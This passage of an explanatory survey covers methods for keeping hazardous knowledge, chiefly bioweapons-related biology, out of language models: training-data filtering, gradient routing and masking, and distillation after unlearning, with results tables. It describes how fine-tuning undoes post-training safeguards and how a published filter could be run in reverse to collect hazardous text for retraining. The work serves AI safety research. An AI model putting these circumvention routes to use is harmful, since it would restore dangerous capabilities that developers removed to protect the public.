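Fast relearning doesn't show that data removal failed if a retrained model would relearn the fact just as quickly. But a model that regains a hazardous ability from a handful of examples is a concern whether it stored the details or only enough related knowledge to learn them quickly. The split into T and V can't measure the risk from related knowledge, and Deeb and Roger say the split doesn't work for skills such as programming, because nobody can divide a skill into independent facts and hold some of them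 back.

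## Training experiments that keep knowledge out or confine it

Researchers who test whether knowledge from pretraining can be recovered seldom have a comparison model that never learned it, because making one requires pretraining without the relevant text. Several groups have now done this, or have trained models so that the unwanted knowledge collects in a known set of weights, which they then delete.

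### Filtering the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained 6.9-billion-weight language models with and without text related to biological weapons. They were mainly concerned with models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can't stop users from retraining them.

Their filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of blocked terms, such as "pathogen". Another language model had compiled the list from 24,453 biology documents in the WMDP collection. About 91% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training data. ModernBERT, a small network the researchers had fine-tuned as a classifier, scores the rest, and the program drops those that score above a threshold. Running ModernBERT took 0.83% of the compute used to train the language model.

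The researchers' "strong" filter skipped the ModernBERT stage and dropped every document with two blocked terms, which removed 8.42% of the main training text and 9.36% of a smaller, more specialised final collection. Their "weak" filter treated the main text the same way but used ModernBERT on the final collection, removing only 4.96% of it. All models were trained on 550 billion tokens, so the filtered ones were trained on some text more than once.

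Always choosing the longest answer to WMDP's biology questions gets 46% correct, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model in the earlier benchmark tables could therefore score well above 25% without knowing the biology. O'Brien and colleagues made two harder tests. The first kept only the 868 questions that three other models had not all guessed correctly from the options alone. The second scored how probable the model found each answer separately, so that it could not compare the options.

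When the models could not compare answer options, the filtered ones scored no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they did worse than the unfiltered model, as intended, but not as badly as models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after training that pushes the activations for hazardous text toward right angles with their original directions. The researchers saw no loss of ability outside biology. However, the unfiltered model had little ability to lose, because they had stopped its training once it reached 50% on the public WMDP questions.

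The difference was larger under retraining. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP biology documents for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added afterwards. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' hazardous knowledge unchanged, as expected if their weights contained nothing to recover.

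The researchers don't consider 10,000 steps many. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They think suitable text may be harder to obtain than computing power, since the WMDP documents and questions, which are fairly harmless stand-ins, cost over $200,000 to make.

Filtering also did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. The researchers had another language model write 1,000 questions about biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract containing the answer. Circuit breaking made models fail even with the abstract, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination held up when the researchers fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract with the questions. This weakness also matters for models with search tools or stored memories, because Xu and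 colleagues warn in their survey that these can reintroduce information developers have removed from the model.

In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tried to strengthen the filter by adding false biology to the training text. This brought no convincing benefit, and fine-tuning filtered models on the false documents often raised their scores. The researchers suspect that the documents, though false, taught the models enough about the subject to guess better.

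Filtering seems to work less well for tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues cite two studies in which models pretrained without toxic or harmful text, then trained to be safe, were sometimes easier to trick than models pretrained on unfiltered text. They suggest that filtering works for precise facts found in few documents but not for behaviour that requires no precise knowledge, plausibly because a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words but can't infer a particular laboratory result from unrelated text.

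### The filter has to know the concept

The filter is a classifier, so keeping hazardous biology out of one network involved teaching another to recognise it. ModernBERT was trained with hazardous documents as positive examples and with ordinary biology and general text as negatives. If the negatives had been general text alone, it could have separated the classes by treating all biology as hazardous.

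Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, report that the biology classifier of O'Brien and colleagues catches 98% of hazardous documents at a setting where only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. A developer who raises the threshold to keep more harmless documents will miss more hazardous ones, and the language model will then learn from them.

Someone could also easily reverse such a filter by running it over a large collection of web pages and keeping what it rejects. The rejected pages would be rich in hazardous text and suitable for retraining a filtered model. ModernBERT only scores the pages, and the hazardous content comes from the pages themselves, much as GPT-2 supplied the text when researchers steered it with a small classifier. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code but withheld the filtered documents as a precaution.

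### Giving unwanted knowledge its own weights

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, keep the labelled text in the training data but limit which weights it can change. To remove a topic, they proceed in three steps:

1. They add extra units to some layers of an untrained network.
2. They train on all the text. For selected words in documents about the topic, they reduce, block or even reverse the changes to the original units in those layers, so the extra units do most of the learning.
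3. They delete the extra units and briefly train the remaining network on other text to repair the damage.

They first tried this on a model with 28 million weights, trained on children's stories. The forget set was the fifth of the stories that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When the researchers labelled only some of these stories, routing removed more knowledge than filtering, even after they retrained the models on 64 forest stories. When they labelled all of them, filtering withstood retraining best, and routing did about as well as RMU once they corrected for the damage routing did to the whole model. That damage grew as they routed more text.

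Routing can work despite missing labels because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption. The extra units learn about forests from the labelled stories and then help to predict the unlabelled ones. This leaves less error for training to correct elsewhere, so the original units learn less about forests. In a larger model, they routed only the word "California" to one position in the activation vector. After training, the words most closely tied to that position also included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas".

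A test on a model with 700 million weights was less convincing. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "RNA", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units raised the prediction error by 1.69 on WMDP biology text, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After 32 steps of repair on web text and a short retraining on two WMDP documents, the increases were 0.18 on biology text and 0.03 on web text. Some of the loss was therefore specific to biology, but most of the initial loss was in general ability.

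Selective gradient masking, which Shilov and colleagues developed in a research programme run by Anthropic, prepares the rest of the network for the deletion. They reserve one of the 32 attention heads in each layer, along with 64 of the thousands of units in its small network. Training then depends on the label:

| Text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Only the reserved ones |
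| Labelled as acceptable | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

For unwanted text, the program calculates every gradient as usual and then discards those for the unreserved weights. In simplified form, each weight w becomes

w − ηmg,

where g is its gradient, η is the size of the step, and m is 1 for a reserved weight and 0 for any other. The acceptable text teaches the rest of the network to manage without the reserved weights. After training, the researchers set the reserved weights to zero.

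Their method blocks gradients at a different place from the original method by Cloud and colleagues, which blocked them at the activations. Blocking them there also keeps them from reaching earlier layers, which disrupts training in those layers. In a comparison on Wikipedia text, a model trained with the original method ended up performing about as well as a model trained on filtered data had after 20% of its training.

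### Labelling errors and lost compute

Shilov and colleagues measured the effect of labelling errors by training a 64-million-weight model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. In one run they left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. They call the ratio of these two token counts leakage, and here it was 0.7%. Under filtering it would be 100%, because any Spanish text the filter missed would train the model normally.

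Leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. If that trend continued, masking would suit large models well. But Spanish and English have mostly different words, so they are probably much easier to separate than hazardous and ordinary biology.

Shilov and colleagues also checked which weights the unlabelled text would change. Spanish text produced the largest relative gradients in the reserved weights, as expected if absorption occurs. But in the other weights, its gradients were nearly as large as those from English text, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. They suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

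In a more realistic experiment, the researchers trained a model with 254 million weights on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The labels came from Wikipedia's topic classifier, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. The researchers compared masking against two filters, a weak one that dropped biology articles and a strict one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

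They expressed each model's error as lost compute. A loss of 7% means that an ordinary model would reach the same error with 7% less compute than it actually used. The last column shows how many steps of fine-tuning on an equal mix of biology and other text brought the biology error back to the ordinary model's level.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | Other subjects | Steps to regain biology |
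|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| RMU | – | – | – | 50 |

The figures are negative because the filtered models used the freed compute to train on other subjects. Masking had the strongest effect on biology and kept more related knowledge than the strict filter, though much less than the weak one. The paper reports the loss of general ability from masking as equivalent to 5% of compute in one place and 6% in another.

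The 350 steps needed to undo masking contained 92 million biology tokens, two-thirds as many as the ordinary model had available in the whole collection (about 137 million). A method could hardly do much better, because even a model that knows no biology can learn it from biology text.

Some of the resistance may have arisen because the masked model was slightly worse at general knowledge than both filtered models. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the masked model's level of general ability. Masking then lasted about as long as the weak filter. The masked model's biology error fell faster at the start, which suggests that the deletion had removed some knowledge only superficially. All these figures measure how well the models predict text, because models this small can't give meaningful results on WMDP.

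### Copying a suppressed model into a fresh network

Filtering and masking can't help a developer who has already trained a model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) start from a trained model and use distillation, in which a student network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a teacher network. Training minimises the KL divergence between the teacher's and student's next-token probabilities, averaged over many positions in the text.

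Their first experiment shows that training a model to act as if it lacks some knowledge is not enough to remove that knowledge. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, until there was almost no difference. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the English-only model learned it. A third network, which started from random weights and was trained to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. Before fine-tuning, this network behaved almost the same as the bilingual model, so the difference in speed must have come from what was left in the bilingual model's weights.

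Training an English-only teacher requires filtered data, which developers hope to avoid, so Lee and colleagues used existing methods to suppress Korean in the bilingual model and used that suppressed model as the teacher. The fresh students relearned Korean far more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The same approach worked for removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

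A student model can be no better than its teacher. In the arithmetic test, the teacher made with RMU still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems and only 62% of the wanted ones, and its student resisted relearning less well. Training the model to give every next token equal probability on unwanted text produced a better teacher, which solved 1.3% of the unwanted problems and 80% of the wanted ones.

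Training a fresh student costs about as much as pretraining again. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues start the student from a damaged copy of the teacher,

(1 − α)θ + αβN,

where θ stands for the teacher's weights and N for random starting weights. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its value and gains a little noise. Distillation then repairs the copy. A larger α makes relearning slower but the repair longer. At the strongest setting, the student matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the compute of that retraining. The suppression step needed labels for less than 0.01% of the training data.

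This estimate is probably too low, because the researchers measured compute in training steps. In distillation, the teacher also has to process the text at every step, which typically adds about a third to the arithmetic when the two networks are the same size. Distillation would then take between 80% and 107% of the compute needed for retraining. The main saving would be in labelling, unless the developer already planned to distil the model to make a cheaper version.

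The evidence for larger models is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied the method to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with two billion weights, using α = 0.25 and no noise. The model relearned WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material more slowly, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers attribute the weaker result to the short repair, which used only 0.015% as much text as the model's original training.

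### Choosing between the methods

| | Data filtering | Gradient masking | Distillation after suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Under 1% for the filter, plus full training if a model already exists | 5–6% of training compute | About full retraining for a fresh student; 60–80% of its steps for a damaged copy |
| Labels | A decision on every document; missed ones count in full | Labels for part of the text; tolerates many missed documents | Under 0.01% of the training data |
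| Related knowledge | Lost compute of 7% (weak) or 67% (strict) on Wikipedia | Lost compute of 38% on Wikipedia | Not measured separately; MMLU 4.88% lower on Gemma |
| Relearning | As slow as masking on Wikipedia; over ten times the resistance of later safeguards at 6.9 billion weights | Seven times as many steps as RMU | Close to filtering in small models; slower than suppression alone on Gemma |

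If a developer can label the data accurately before training, filtering is the simplest choice and has the best evidence that it works at scale. Masking is attractive when the labels are unreliable, and it needs only one network, while SISA needs one per shard. Lizzo and Heck consider SISA rarely practical for language models because of how much storage it needs and because it requires a special training process.

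Masking could also give a developer two models from one training run, one with the reserved weights for approved users and one without them for everyone else. This would have failed in the main Wikipedia experiment, because the model's lost compute on biology was already 85% before the deletion. When Shilov and colleagues reserved more units and let biology text change some shared weights, lost compute was 30% before the deletion and 88% after it.

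In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) present GRAM, a method that puts each category of dangerous knowledge into a separate module that the developer can switch on or off. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, they found evidence that one GRAM model can approximate several models, each trained with a different category filtered out.

### What developers report

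Some developers of leading models filter their training data. Shilov and colleagues cite documents from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google. But O'Brien and colleagues complained in August 2025 that none of the developers who mentioned filtering had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, how they did it, or how they judged the result.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that same month. They used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, then pretrained models from scratch. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, which seems to mean the models lost a third of their advantage over guessing. If guessing gave 25% and the unfiltered model scored 55%, the filtered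 one would score 45%. The models kept their beneficial capabilities, but on this reading they also kept most of the harmful ones the test measured.

None of the studies described here names a deployed frontier model whose developer reports removing knowledge from it after training. This is only weak evidence about what developers do, because they publish little even about filtering. Anthropic says it has not applied GRAM to any Claude model or tested it at the scale of its leading models. It adds that some dangerous capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for filtering or methods like GRAM to separate them cleanly.
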